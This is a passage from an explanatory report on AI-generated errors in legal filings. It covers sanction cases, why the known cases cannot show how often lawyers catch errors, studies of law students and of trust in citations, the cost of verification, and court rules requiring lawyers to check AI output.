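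Opposing lawyers miss fake cases too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. The court refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers seem to have learned about the fabrications only when the court raised them. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes several similar decisions. In one, a Minnesota court wrote that it "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases.

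In a Mississippi case, both sides filed false citations. Lawyers who don't check the citations in their own briefs are unlikely to check the other side's more carefully.

The ABA Journal also describes a California custody dispute over a dog in which neither side's lawyer nor the trial judge caught two invented cases. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited the cases in a letter to the lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. Torres's lawyer answered the letter without noticing, and later drafted a proposed order that cited the cases as real. The trial court adopted the order. When Torres appealed, the higher court agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on the cases, but denied relief because Torres's own lawyer had put them in the order.

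Judges have also issued rulings with AI errors. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. The judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley that staff had used AI tools to help draft the rulings and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. The lawyers probably found these errors because they had lost and were looking for grounds to object, so a similar mistake in an uncontested order might have gone uncorrected.

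Judges who don't trust a brief have to check all of it. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit found fake citations and misrepresentations of the record and had to verify each citation, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. The court fined the lawyers $15,000 each. Few courts could check every filing this closely, so many errors less obvious than an invented case could go unnoticed.

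### Why the cases give no catch rate

To calculate how often lawyers catch AI errors, a researcher would need to know how many faulty drafts they received. Court cases contain only the drafts that a lawyer failed to correct and that someone else later exposed:

known cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an error in the draft × share of those that lawyers miss × share of the missed ones later exposed

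The share of faulty drafts that lawyers catch can't be calculated, because only the number of known cases is available. The database held 1,333 of them in April 2026. Suppose there were 100,000 faulty drafts in total. If every one that lawyers missed came to light, they missed 1,333 and caught 98.7%. If only one in twenty came to light, they missed 26,660 and caught about 73%.

Many of those 1,333 cases involve people without a lawyer, so the 587 cases from October involving American lawyers are a better starting point, although the result is just as uncertain. Each column of the table is based on an assumed 100,000 faulty drafts.

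| Share of missed errors later exposed | Catch rate with 1,333 known cases | Catch rate with 587 known cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| One in five | 93% | 97% |
| One in twenty | 73% | 88% |
| One in fifty | 33% | 71% |

The estimated catch rate depends just as much on the assumed number of faulty drafts. If one in twenty missed errors comes to light, 587 known cases imply 11,740 misses. Lawyers would then have caught 41% of faulty drafts if they had received 20,000 of them, and 98.8% if they had received a million.

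Many errors probably never enter the database. *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (The Volokh Conspiracy, March 2025) described a Westlaw search for recent opinions mentioning the problem. Eight of the 11 opinions came from federal trial courts and only one from a state trial court, even though state trial courts hear the overwhelming majority of American cases. Their opinions rarely reach Westlaw, so a researcher who relies on published opinions would miss most of what happens there.

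Lawyers can also resolve errors privately. If the lawyer in *Flycatcher* had corrected the errors in the brief when the other side asked, the court might never have written about them. Some cases settle before a judge reads the brief, and a judge who rejects an argument for other reasons may never look up its citations.

The share of errors that is discovered also depends on the type of error, since an invented case is much easier to expose than a misdescribed holding. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs that cite an invented case and 1,000 that only misdescribe a real one. If half of the invented cases and only 5% of the misdescribed ones are discovered, courts will report 500 errors of the first kind and 50 of the second. Invented cases would then appear ten times as common, although lawyers filed both equally often. Misused real authorities appear in 42% of database entries, and that share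 may therefore understate how common the error is.

The growth of the database also doesn't show that lawyers have become more careless. The State Bar of Texas found that AI use among its attorneys roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026, while the number of cases in the database involving American lawyers rose from 14 in all of 2024 to 361 in a little over nine months of 2026. More users alone can't explain an increase that large. But lawyers who already used AI may use it for more of their work, and their opponents and judges have become much more alert. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a trend of courts expecting each side to check the other's citations. More checking will bring more cases to light even if lawyers make no more mistakes than before.

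The same missing information can make the problem look tiny. LexBlog calculates that there has been one documented hallucination for every 41,000 cases filed since the start of 2023, but notes that this counts only the errors someone caught and that the total includes cases in which nobody used AI. If lawyers or litigants had used AI in one case in a hundred, the same count would mean one documented hallucination for every 410 of those cases, which would still leave out the errors nobody caught.

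### Checking real filings

The best way to measure how many errors reach courts would be to check every citation in a random sample of filings, but the larger collections of faulty filings were not built that way. Liu and colleagues compiled more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations from their own research and public lists of known incidents, including Charlotin's. Their collection shows that the problem is widespread, but not what share of filings have it.

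Filevine, a legal software company, used its AI tool LOIS to check 2,073 citations in filings from 68 federal cases in which a judge had already found problems with a lawyer's citations. The tool verified 61.8% of them. Some of the rest may be real, because software can fail to find a real case, and the result doesn't show how common errors are in ordinary filings, because these were chosen for their errors. But a lawyer who spot-checked even these filings could have missed the errors, because a citation picked at random would have been fine more than half the time.

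*The New Pro Se* (2026) measured how many legal citations appear in federal complaints by people representing themselves, but not how many of those citations are wrong. Among complaints not written on a standard form, those flagged as AI-written had a median of 6.01 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 3.98 before ChatGPT's release. Courts therefore have about 50% more citations to check in a complaint of the same length, and the people who file these complaints are poorly equipped to check the citations before filing.

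Any auditor would also need to know how many mistakes lawyers made before they had AI. Liu and colleagues found some of these mistakes by accident while testing whether software could detect false citations. They collected 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021 and inserted errors into excerpts from them, assuming that the originals were accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, also flagged passages that the researchers had not changed, and some of those contained the original lawyers' mistakes.

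The researchers list 17 clear mistakes, most of them small. Seven are misspelled case names, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. Five are wrong volume or page numbers, and five are inaccurate quotations. One brief quoted the phrase "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad". The researchers also could not find three cited cases on Westlaw, but they were not confident that the cases didn't exist. One of these citations had an obvious typo, which may be why the search failed.

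A lawyer looking for *Plyler v. Doe* would find it even if the citation left a letter out of the name, but no search will find a case that ChatGPT invented. Fabricated citations also appeared before AI, though Liu and colleagues describe them as rare. They cite a 2009 filing in Puerto Rico that discusses a made-up citation.

These 17 mistakes can't be turned into an error rate for human lawyers. The researchers checked only what GPT-5 had flagged, so they would have missed any other errors. They also limited this review to citations that seemed not to exist, mismatched case names and inaccurate quotations. They did not systematically look for real cases that the original lawyers had misdescribed, which is the kind of error Howe made with *Washington* and *Anthony*. Lawyers overstated what precedents supported before AI too, and without knowing how often, nobody can say how much AI has added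 to the problem.

A proper audit would be slow. About 10% of the distinct citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener, the free database the researchers used. Treating every missing case as fake would wrongly accuse many lawyers, so someone would have to look up the missing cases in Westlaw or Lexis and then read the opinions to check the holdings.

Even a perfect audit of filings could not show how often lawyers catch errors, because it would count only the errors they missed. Suppose an audit found that 2% of AI-assisted filings contained a false citation. That could mean that 2% of the AI drafts contained one and lawyers caught none, or that 20% did and lawyers corrected nine out of ten of those drafts. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the AI drafts with the filed versions, or give lawyers drafts with known errors and count how many they find.

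## Why does fluent legal writing get past a lawyer's check?

A lawyer can miss an AI error by not opening the cited source, or by opening it and not noticing that it doesn't support the AI's claim. Court records rarely show which happened. Experiments with law students, and with members of the public reading AI answers, suggest several reasons a polished draft gets less scrutiny than it needs, but none of the experiments measured how many errors practicing lawyers find.

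### Trials with law students

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared work that law students did using Vincent, using OpenAI's o1-preview and without AI. Vincent searched a legal database before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, a type that works through a problem before responding. Both versions date from 2024 and are far behind current products.

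The 127 students were in the later years of their degrees at the University of Minnesota and the University of Michigan. Each completed six assignments, such as a client email, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), they did two with each tool and two without AI, and the researchers chose at random which tool went with which assignment. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but did not fund the trial.

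The table combines results from LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release that quotes the researchers' counts.

| Result | Vincent | o1-preview | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in quality, on four of the six assignments | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% | Baseline |
| Time saved, on five of the six assignments | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% | Baseline |
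| Hallucinations in the finished work | 3 | 11 | 4 |

The gains in quality were larger than in an earlier trial with GPT-4. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

vLex advertised that Vincent hallucinated less than the students did. The difference is three hallucinations against four, which means nothing in a trial of this size. Even the gap between o1-preview and unaided work is uncertain. If the two were equally prone to hallucinations, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still occur by chance about 12% of the time.

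The counts also cover only the errors left in the finished work. Calculating a catch rate from them, or from the court cases, would also require a count of the errors in the AI's answers.

*From Process to Evidence* concludes that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely a person is to notice. Liu and colleagues came close to measuring this when they inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs, but they gave their 1,300 excerpts to AI models, not lawyers. No published experiment seems to have given lawyers AI-written work with planted errors and counted how many they caught.

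In the nearest equivalent study, the University of Warwick's *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, second-year economics and management students judged the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers as part of a graded assessment. Only 20% identified the hallucinations, though stronger students did better. The students knew they were being graded on judging accuracy, so most of them probably tried to find the errors. Lawyers have more training and better databases, so their catch rate could be much higher.

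### Good style without good research

A clear, well-organized legal memo used to be some evidence that its writer had done the research. Writing one took time and skill, and a lawyer who had not read the cases would usually struggle to explain them well. With AI, producing polished writing takes little time or skill, so good style is now weaker evidence of research.

The trial by Schwarcz and colleagues supports the first part of this explanation. Both tools made the students' work clearer, better organized and more professional, but the evidence that they made it more accurate was mixed. The one exception, LawSites reports, was that o1-preview improved accuracy when the assignment focused on a single document the researchers supplied. When the researchers read the submissions knowing which tool each student had used, they also found that AI-assisted work was largely free of typos and other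 distracting errors.

A citation that ChatGPT invents gives a proofreader little warning because it usually has the right format and a plausible name. Many of the human mistakes that Liu and colleagues found in older briefs were misspelled case names and wrong page numbers, which a careful proofreader might spot. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* argues that the proofreading skills lawyers develop over their careers are poorly suited to finding AI errors, and that even diligent lawyers miss them. This is a practitioner's argument, not a measurement, but it is consistent with *Farris*, where false quotations remained in the draft after six hours of work on it.

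Confident wording is no better a guide to accuracy than fluent wording. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three AI products 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked each to rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

| Product | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with confidence of 9 or 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 |
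| Meta AI | 19 | 19 |

Perplexity, for example, invented a seven-day period for a seller to fix a breach of contract, when the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice. The prompt told each product to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict, which John and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the ratings. But lawyers often ask for a definite answer too, and a user who relied on Meta AI's confidence would have had no warning of any of its errors.

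None of this shows that readers mistake good style for good research. Researchers could test that by giving lawyers the same legal error in a polished memo and in a clumsy one, and comparing how many notice it. Some readers evidently do notice weak research in polished writing, since Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes polished filings that cite real cases but contain little sign that a lawyer engaged with the research.

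### Citations that nobody opens

Citations let people check an answer, but they can also make checking seem unnecessary. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own, read the answers and rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10.

Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations got links from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, and the rest got random links taken from other people's questions. A random link is an extreme form of misgrounded citation, since the page is real but has nothing to do with the answer.

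Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random. They trusted random links less than relevant ones, so some noticed that something was wrong. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

The number of citations had a small effect on trust ratings, explaining less than 1% of their variation according to a calculation from the published test statistics. The test treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the result looks more certain than it is.

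The researchers tracked mouse movements and found that participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 114 never checked one. Hovering over a link displayed its web address, so some of the checks may have been only a glance.

Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. They may have checked because they already distrusted the answer, or they may have lost trust after finding that the link was irrelevant. Ding and colleagues favor the first explanation, which would mean that people mostly check answers that already look doubtful. A lawyer who did the same would skip the most convincing misgrounded citations.

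The participants earned two dollars each and risked nothing by accepting a bad answer, so lawyers probably check far more often than 10% of the time. In John and colleagues' survey of 380 law students in India, 52.6% said they only "sometimes" cross-check AI output, although 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases could have contempt-of-court consequences. These are the students' own reports, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

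### Aids for checking AI summaries

Software can make it easier to compare an AI answer with its source. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype built for this purpose. A deposition is sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial, and the nine transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines.

A language model extracts short factual statements, called nuggets, from the transcript and records the page and line numbers that support each one. A model then checks whether an AI-written summary includes each nugget in full, in part or not at all, and whether the summary's citations support its claims.

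One of the prototype's two screens places two summaries side by side to help a lawyer choose between them. Facts in both summaries are green, and facts in only one are blue or yellow. A separate list shows facts from the transcript that both summaries omit. Clicking a fact's citation takes the lawyer to the relevant testimony.

The other screen helps the lawyer correct a single summary by showing the transcript on one side and suggested corrections on the other. In one example, the summary states that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony mentions the $10 million but not life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. A reader who confirmed only the number would miss this small misgrounded claim.

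The paper describes the software without testing it on users, so there is no evidence that lawyers found more errors with it. The list of omitted facts is the most promising feature, because omissions are otherwise hard to notice. But the list, too, comes from a language model. If the model overlooks a fact in the transcript, the list won't include it, and a lawyer who treats the list as complete may be less likely to look for it.

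An older experiment, by Norkute and colleagues (2021), did test highlighting on people. According to *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), two legally trained employees reviewed one-sentence AI summaries of complaints. When the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the summary, the average review took 83 seconds instead of 148. A second method, which highlighted words shared by the summary and the complaint, saved no time.

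The reviewers also said the first kind of highlighting made them trust the summaries more. They may have worked faster because they found the relevant passages sooner, or because they read less of the rest. The time and trust results don't distinguish between these explanations. If the reviewers read less, they could miss something important that the AI summary left out and nobody highlighted.

Nielsen and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 206 law students, who had to find text in a complaint and judge the complaint's quality. Highlighting cut their time by 30% without lowering the quality of their work on any measure, while one-sentence summaries made no difference. Giving students both helped less than highlighting alone. So help with reading doesn't always make people careless, at least when the AI points them back to the original text.

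### Starting from a finished draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) demonstrated it with German legal professionals, who rolled a pair of dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. The researchers had secretly loaded the dice. The participants all knew that dice have nothing to do with sentencing, but those who rolled a nine gave average sentences of about eight months, and those who rolled a three gave about five.

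An AI draft is a much more persuasive starting point than a roll of the dice. A lawyer who reads in the draft that a court reversed a sentence "because the defendant had not directed anyone" may look for that reason in the opinion and skim past the paragraph that gives a different one. A lawyer who read the opinion first wouldn't be looking for that reason. But the dice experiment can't show how strongly a written draft affects a cite-check, because a number is a very different anchor from a legal argument.

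If anchoring were the main problem, lawyers could protect themselves by working out their own answer before consulting AI. A 2026 trial by Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. About 100 law students worked on an unfamiliar problem about restrictions attached to personal property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, sets out its four stages:

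| Stage | Time limit | Who used AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarize the law from five sources | 75 minutes | One group |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Apply the law to a client's problem | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the client memo | 20 minutes | Everyone |

In Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, students who used AI in the first stage wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better. They also did better in the third stage, when nobody had AI. The researchers had predicted that early use of AI would weaken students' understanding of the law, but it did not. So starting with an AI summary does not necessarily leave lawyers with a weaker understanding of the subject than starting without AI.

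In the revision stage, by contrast, students with weak memos often improved them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those with strong memos sometimes made them worse. These students had already spent up to an hour on their own analysis, but having an independent answer did not reliably stop them from accepting harmful changes.

Some of this pattern could be regression to the mean. A memo that scores unusually well probably benefited from some luck, so its second score will tend to be lower, and the reverse holds for weak memos. Every student revised with AI, so there was no comparison group to show how large this effect was. The grades also measured the memos' overall quality, not how many false statements Gemini introduced or how many of them the students rejected.

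### Rare errors and tight deadlines

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

The same may happen as legal tools improve. A lawyer who has checked 50 citations without finding an error has less reason to study the next one closely. But lawyers would probably still miss fewer errors in total with a more reliable tool. If the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment applied to 1,000 citations, lawyers would miss 35 errors from a tool that was wrong half the time and three from one that was wrong 1% of the time. The danger is greatest for lawyers who stop checking because they have not found an error for a long time.

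The survey by John and colleagues is consistent with this. Students who had seen fake citations several times rated how often they verified AI output at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had never seen one. Finding fakes may have made these students more careful, or they may have found more because they already checked more often.

Evidence from medicine suggests that reviewers who know what a text should say can correct most errors when errors are frequent. *For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinician who approves a note was usually at the appointment and can compare the text with memory, which a lawyer checking an unfamiliar case can't do. Even clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to spot, according to the same review.

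Automation bias is the broader tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Those with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than those without one. They missed events the aid didn't report, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments showed it was wrong.

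People in the legal system do not always defer to software, though. Many American courts use risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. Nielsen and colleagues describe research that found these scores had little or no effect on judges' decisions. One study estimated that about half of the officials required to use them complied only on paper and often decided something else. Judges probably defer less because they already have their own view of a defendant and can set the score aside, whereas lawyers usually ask an AI research tool a question because they don't know the answer.

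Lawyers often blame errors on deadlines, as the partner who drafted a motion with Claude did in the case about the former Homeland Security official. Bednar's trial also suggests that time pressure may matter. Students had only 20 minutes for the revision, after up to two hours and 25 minutes of other work, and the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are very short of time or mentally tired. But the trial could not show that time pressure caused the poor revisions, because every student had the same 20 minutes.

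### Which errors each explanation fits

These explanations don't apply equally to every kind of error. When a case is invented, good style, reassuring citations and the rarity of errors can explain only why a lawyer didn't look it up, because a simple search would show that the case doesn't exist, however convincing it looks.

When a draft misdescribes a real case, the lawyer can find the case, open it and still misunderstand it. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* said misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

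| Error | What would expose it | Most plausible reason for missing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented case | Looking it up | The lawyer did not look |
| False quotation from a real case | Searching the opinion for the words | The lawyer confirmed that the case exists and stopped there |
| Real case that the draft misdescribes | Reading the holding | The lawyer did not open the case, or read it expecting to find what the draft said |
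| Relevant case that the draft omits | Repeating the research | The draft seemed complete |

*From Process to Evidence* argues that the only way to find an omission in a draft is to redo the work, so even a reader who distrusted every sentence could miss one. An omission can therefore go unnoticed without automation bias.

### Did the lawyers check at all?

Many of the court cases have a simpler explanation than these experiments offer, which is that the lawyers did not look up the citations. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, roughly half the cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist or were wrongly labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions, UIC Law Library reports. If half the citations are false, looking up three at random will expose at least one about 88% of the time, and looking up five will about 97% of the time. The lawyer, whom the court fined $5,000, almost certainly had not checked even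 a few.

Some lawyers don't check their citations even after a warning. Advocate Magazine describes a lawyer in *Campos* whose opponent pointed out that her filing relied on fabricated cases. She accused him of incompetence because he couldn't find them. She may have trusted the AI more than she trusted her opponent, or asked it to confirm its own citations, as the lawyers in *Mata* did. A search of a legal database would have shown that the cases didn't exist.

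A rule that requires checking does not ensure that lawyers check. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy that lawyers must independently verify AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed hallucinations. *From Process to Evidence* criticizes the policy for not specifying how much verification was enough. That criticism is fair for misdescribed holdings, but any reasonable reading of the policy would have included looking up the cases.

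Lawyers probably skip the check entirely less often than court cases suggest, because opponents and judges find invented cases most easily. In the 42% of database entries that involve misused real authorities, the lawyer may have skipped the check or may have checked and missed the error.

Some lawyers also put effort into the wrong kind of check. Howe spent six hours adding to the draft of the *Farris* brief, and a second review at Sullivan & Cromwell still missed hallucinated citations. A reviewer can read every sentence for logic, tone and grammar without opening a source, and still believe they have checked the document. In *Lacey*, the second firm may not have known that there was AI-generated research to check.

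### Telling a failed check from a skipped one

For errors that a lawyer can find by opening the cited source, the catch rate has two parts:

catch rate = share of faulty citations opened × share of errors noticed once opened

A catch rate of 50% could mean that lawyers open half the faulty citations and notice every error, or that they open all of them and notice half. Reminders, cite-check deadlines and a second reviewer might help in the first situation. In the second, lawyers would need more time, more knowledge of the subject or a better way to compare the draft with the source. If lawyers opened citations as rarely as the participants in Ding's experiment, they would catch at most about one in ten of these errors.

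An experiment could measure how often lawyers skip checks and how often they check but miss the error. Researchers would give lawyers AI-written memos containing a known number of invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed holdings, and record which sources the lawyers opened and for how long. If lawyers mostly skip checks, they would miss many invented cases but find most of the other errors in the sources they open. If they mostly fail at checking, they would catch nearly all the invented cases but still miss misdescribed holdings in opinions they have read.

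The memos would also need plenty of correct citations, because a lawyer who rejected every citation would have a perfect catch rate. *From Process to Evidence* points out that good judgment about a tool means both accepting its correct output and rejecting its errors. Half the participants could receive a warning that the memo contained errors. If the warning greatly improved their results, the other half had probably not looked hard enough. If it made little difference, as it might judging by the business students' 20%, the errors were hard to see.

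Researchers could answer part of the question sooner by using records from real work. A vendor could count how often users open the cases linked in an answer before copying the answer. Courts could ask a lawyer who has filed a false citation for the search history from the research session. The history would show whether the lawyer opened the case, but not how carefully they read it.

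## How much work is a full check, and can rules or software reduce it?

A lawyer who opens every cited source spends most of that time on claims that turn out to be true. Suppose an AI answer contains 18 claims, which is about the average for GPT-5 with BM25 on GDPR answers in the tests by Das and colleagues. If a lawyer needs six minutes to check each claim against its source, a full check takes 108 minutes. The six minutes are only illustrative. A lawyer can look up a citation in seconds but may need an hour to read a long opinion, and one reading can settle several claims that cite the same case.

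That system hallucinated in 1.5% of its claims, so a reviewer would read about 67 claims, on average, for each hallucination found:

time per error found = time per claim / claim-level rate

At six minutes per claim, that is 6.7 hours. The table shows the same calculation for other rates, including the 0.2% that Harvey reported for its own assistant.

| Claim-level rate | Claims read per error found | Time per error found (illustrative) |
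| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 1 hour |
| 3% | 33 | 3.3 hours |
| 1.5% | 67 | 6.7 hours |
| 0.2% | 500 | 50 hours |

These figures hold only if the reviewer notices every error. A reviewer who noticed only half of them would spend twice as long per error found.

A better tool therefore makes checking feel less worthwhile. About four in five of the GDPR answers from GPT-5 with BM25 contained no hallucination, so a lawyer would usually finish the 108-minute check without finding anything. Rare errors are also easier to overlook. But a client who loses an appeal because of a misdescribed case is harmed just as much whether the tool gets one claim in ten wrong or one in 500. If a tool gets 10% of claims wrong and a lawyer catches 90% of those errors, 1% of claims are still wrong after checking. If the same lawyer switches to a tool that gets 1.5% of claims wrong and stops checking, all of those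 errors get through.

A whole brief takes much longer to check than one answer. Liu and colleagues found 27,949 distinct citations in 323 federal appeals briefs from 2012 to 2021, an average of at least 86 per brief. At six minutes each, checking 86 citations takes more than eight hours. Newer AI models may also cite cases that lawyers are less likely to know. The cases cited by GPT-3.5 models were mostly landmarks, which later cases had cited a median of more than 500 times. For GPT-4o models, the median was as low as 105.

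### The verification-value paradox

Checking AI output can take as much time as the AI saves. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that this happens often in legal practice, leaving AI with negligible net value. He reasons that lawyers have overriding duties to be honest and not to mislead the court, but language models have no connection to reality and nobody can see how they reach an answer. Lawyers therefore have to verify the output by hand, and the more work they give to AI, the more they have to verify.

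Yuvaraj defines net value as the savings in time and money minus the cost of verification, according to a passage of the paper quoted on Xira. Above the Law quotes the paper's conclusion that people grossly overestimate AI's value to legal practice because they underestimate that cost. Yuvaraj also argues that trust makes the problem worse, since mistakes cost clients more when lawyers rely on AI more heavily (The Lawyer Mag's *Lawyers should weigh possible reputational cost of AI use*).

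The paper makes an argument about lawyers' duties and does not measure how long checking takes. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) criticizes it for this. It argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and other people's drafts, and that even a draft that is 60% good saves time because editing is faster than writing from scratch. It adds that many litigators already rely on cases they haven't read, copying citations from old documents. A lawyer objected in the comments that searching for an invented case can take a long time because the search never succeeds, and that lawyers also have to look for what the AI left out.

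The critique gives no timings for checked work either. The best measurements come from the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which AI saved law students 12% to 37% of their time on five of six assignments. On a five-hour task, that would be 36 to 111 minutes. An additional 108-minute check would cancel nearly all of even the largest saving. The students' times included any checking they chose to do, but some hallucinations remained in their finished work, so the trial did not measure the time saved after a full check.

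On the other hand, much of a full check may not be additional work. A lawyer researching without AI also has to read cases, and often finds the right one by reading several wrong ones. The fair comparison is:

net time saved = time without AI − time with AI, including a full check

If the lawyer in the example would have spent half of the 108 minutes reading the same cases anyway, the check adds only 54 minutes. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore weakest when AI quickly finds cases that the lawyer would have had to read, rather than adding citations that the lawyer would not otherwise have needed.

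AI can also be useful for work that needs little checking. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes the burden of verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. For example, a lawyer who asks for a list of cases to read loses only a few seconds on an invented one, and can read the others without first checking the AI's descriptions of them. The New Jersey public defender's office explored using language models in its daily work, but *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) treats the failure rates of generated answers as unacceptable when a defendant's case depends on them. The paper instead studies retrieval, which similarly gives lawyers documents to read, but only ones that exist.

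### The professional duty to check

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of professional conduct, which states adapt and enforce. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise assistants who are not lawyers. In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied these and other duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory.

Opinion 512 lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to reread every contract in the full set. The opinion also accepts that experience with a tool designed for legal work may justify less checking. A writer in the National Law Review calls this "precisely the wrong guidance" for case research, because vendors keep changing their tools and past experience may not predict a tool's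 current reliability. The criticism has some merit, but the opinion is stricter about court filings. Lawyers must review AI output, including the citations and analysis, and correct any errors before submitting it.

In federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure separately requires lawyers to make an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances before signing a filing. By signing, they certify that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge in *Mata* as saying that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The judge sanctioned the lawyers under Rule 11 and the court's inherent power, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

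In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit stated the duty more broadly. Lawyers must verify both "the citations and propositions" they submit, whatever tools they use, and carefully examine every citation. Howe's reliance on "staff" to supervise the AI's work did not satisfy Rule 5.3, and the fact that the cited sources were real was no excuse. Citing the audit by Magesh and colleagues, the court warned that lawyers must also understand the risks of tools from trusted legal companies. A lawyer who checked only a sample of a brief's citations would not meet this standard, even with a very accurate tool.

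The English High Court's ruling in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) applies the duty to check AI research to advice for clients as well as court documents. Lawyers must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's legislation database, the National Archives' database of judgments or a reputable publisher's database. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it covers reliance on a trainee's work.

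The judges wanted heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure that their lawyers comply, and warned that courts would ask whether they had. They said public criticism alone would rarely be enough when a lawyer submits fake material. A court can also order the lawyer to pay costs, refer them to a regulator or begin contempt proceedings, which can lead to two years in prison. For contempt, the lawyer must know that the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true, so carelessness is not enough.

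One error in *Ayinde* concerned a real statute. A barrister wrote that a council must house a homeless applicant while it reviews its decision, and cited section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996. The section says only that the council "may" do so. To catch the mistake, a checker would have had to read the section, not just confirm that it exists.

*From Process to Evidence* lists five choices for lawyers when a full check takes a lot of work: decline the task, work without the tool, use it only for parts they can verify, verify everything anyway, or verify what they can and accept the remaining risk. It says some of these choices could still expose a lawyer to liability. None allows a lawyer to rely on the tool without any review.

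### Court rules adopted in 2026

Several courts have recently adopted rules that make the duty explicit. LexBlog (2026) reports that New York's rule, which took effect on June 1, 2026, lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to verify independently that their filings contain no fabricated authorities or other false information.

Florida's rule took effect two weeks later and also covers people without a lawyer. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Several of the state's judicial circuits had already required filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) calls these requirements a "patchwork" and bars local courts from imposing them.

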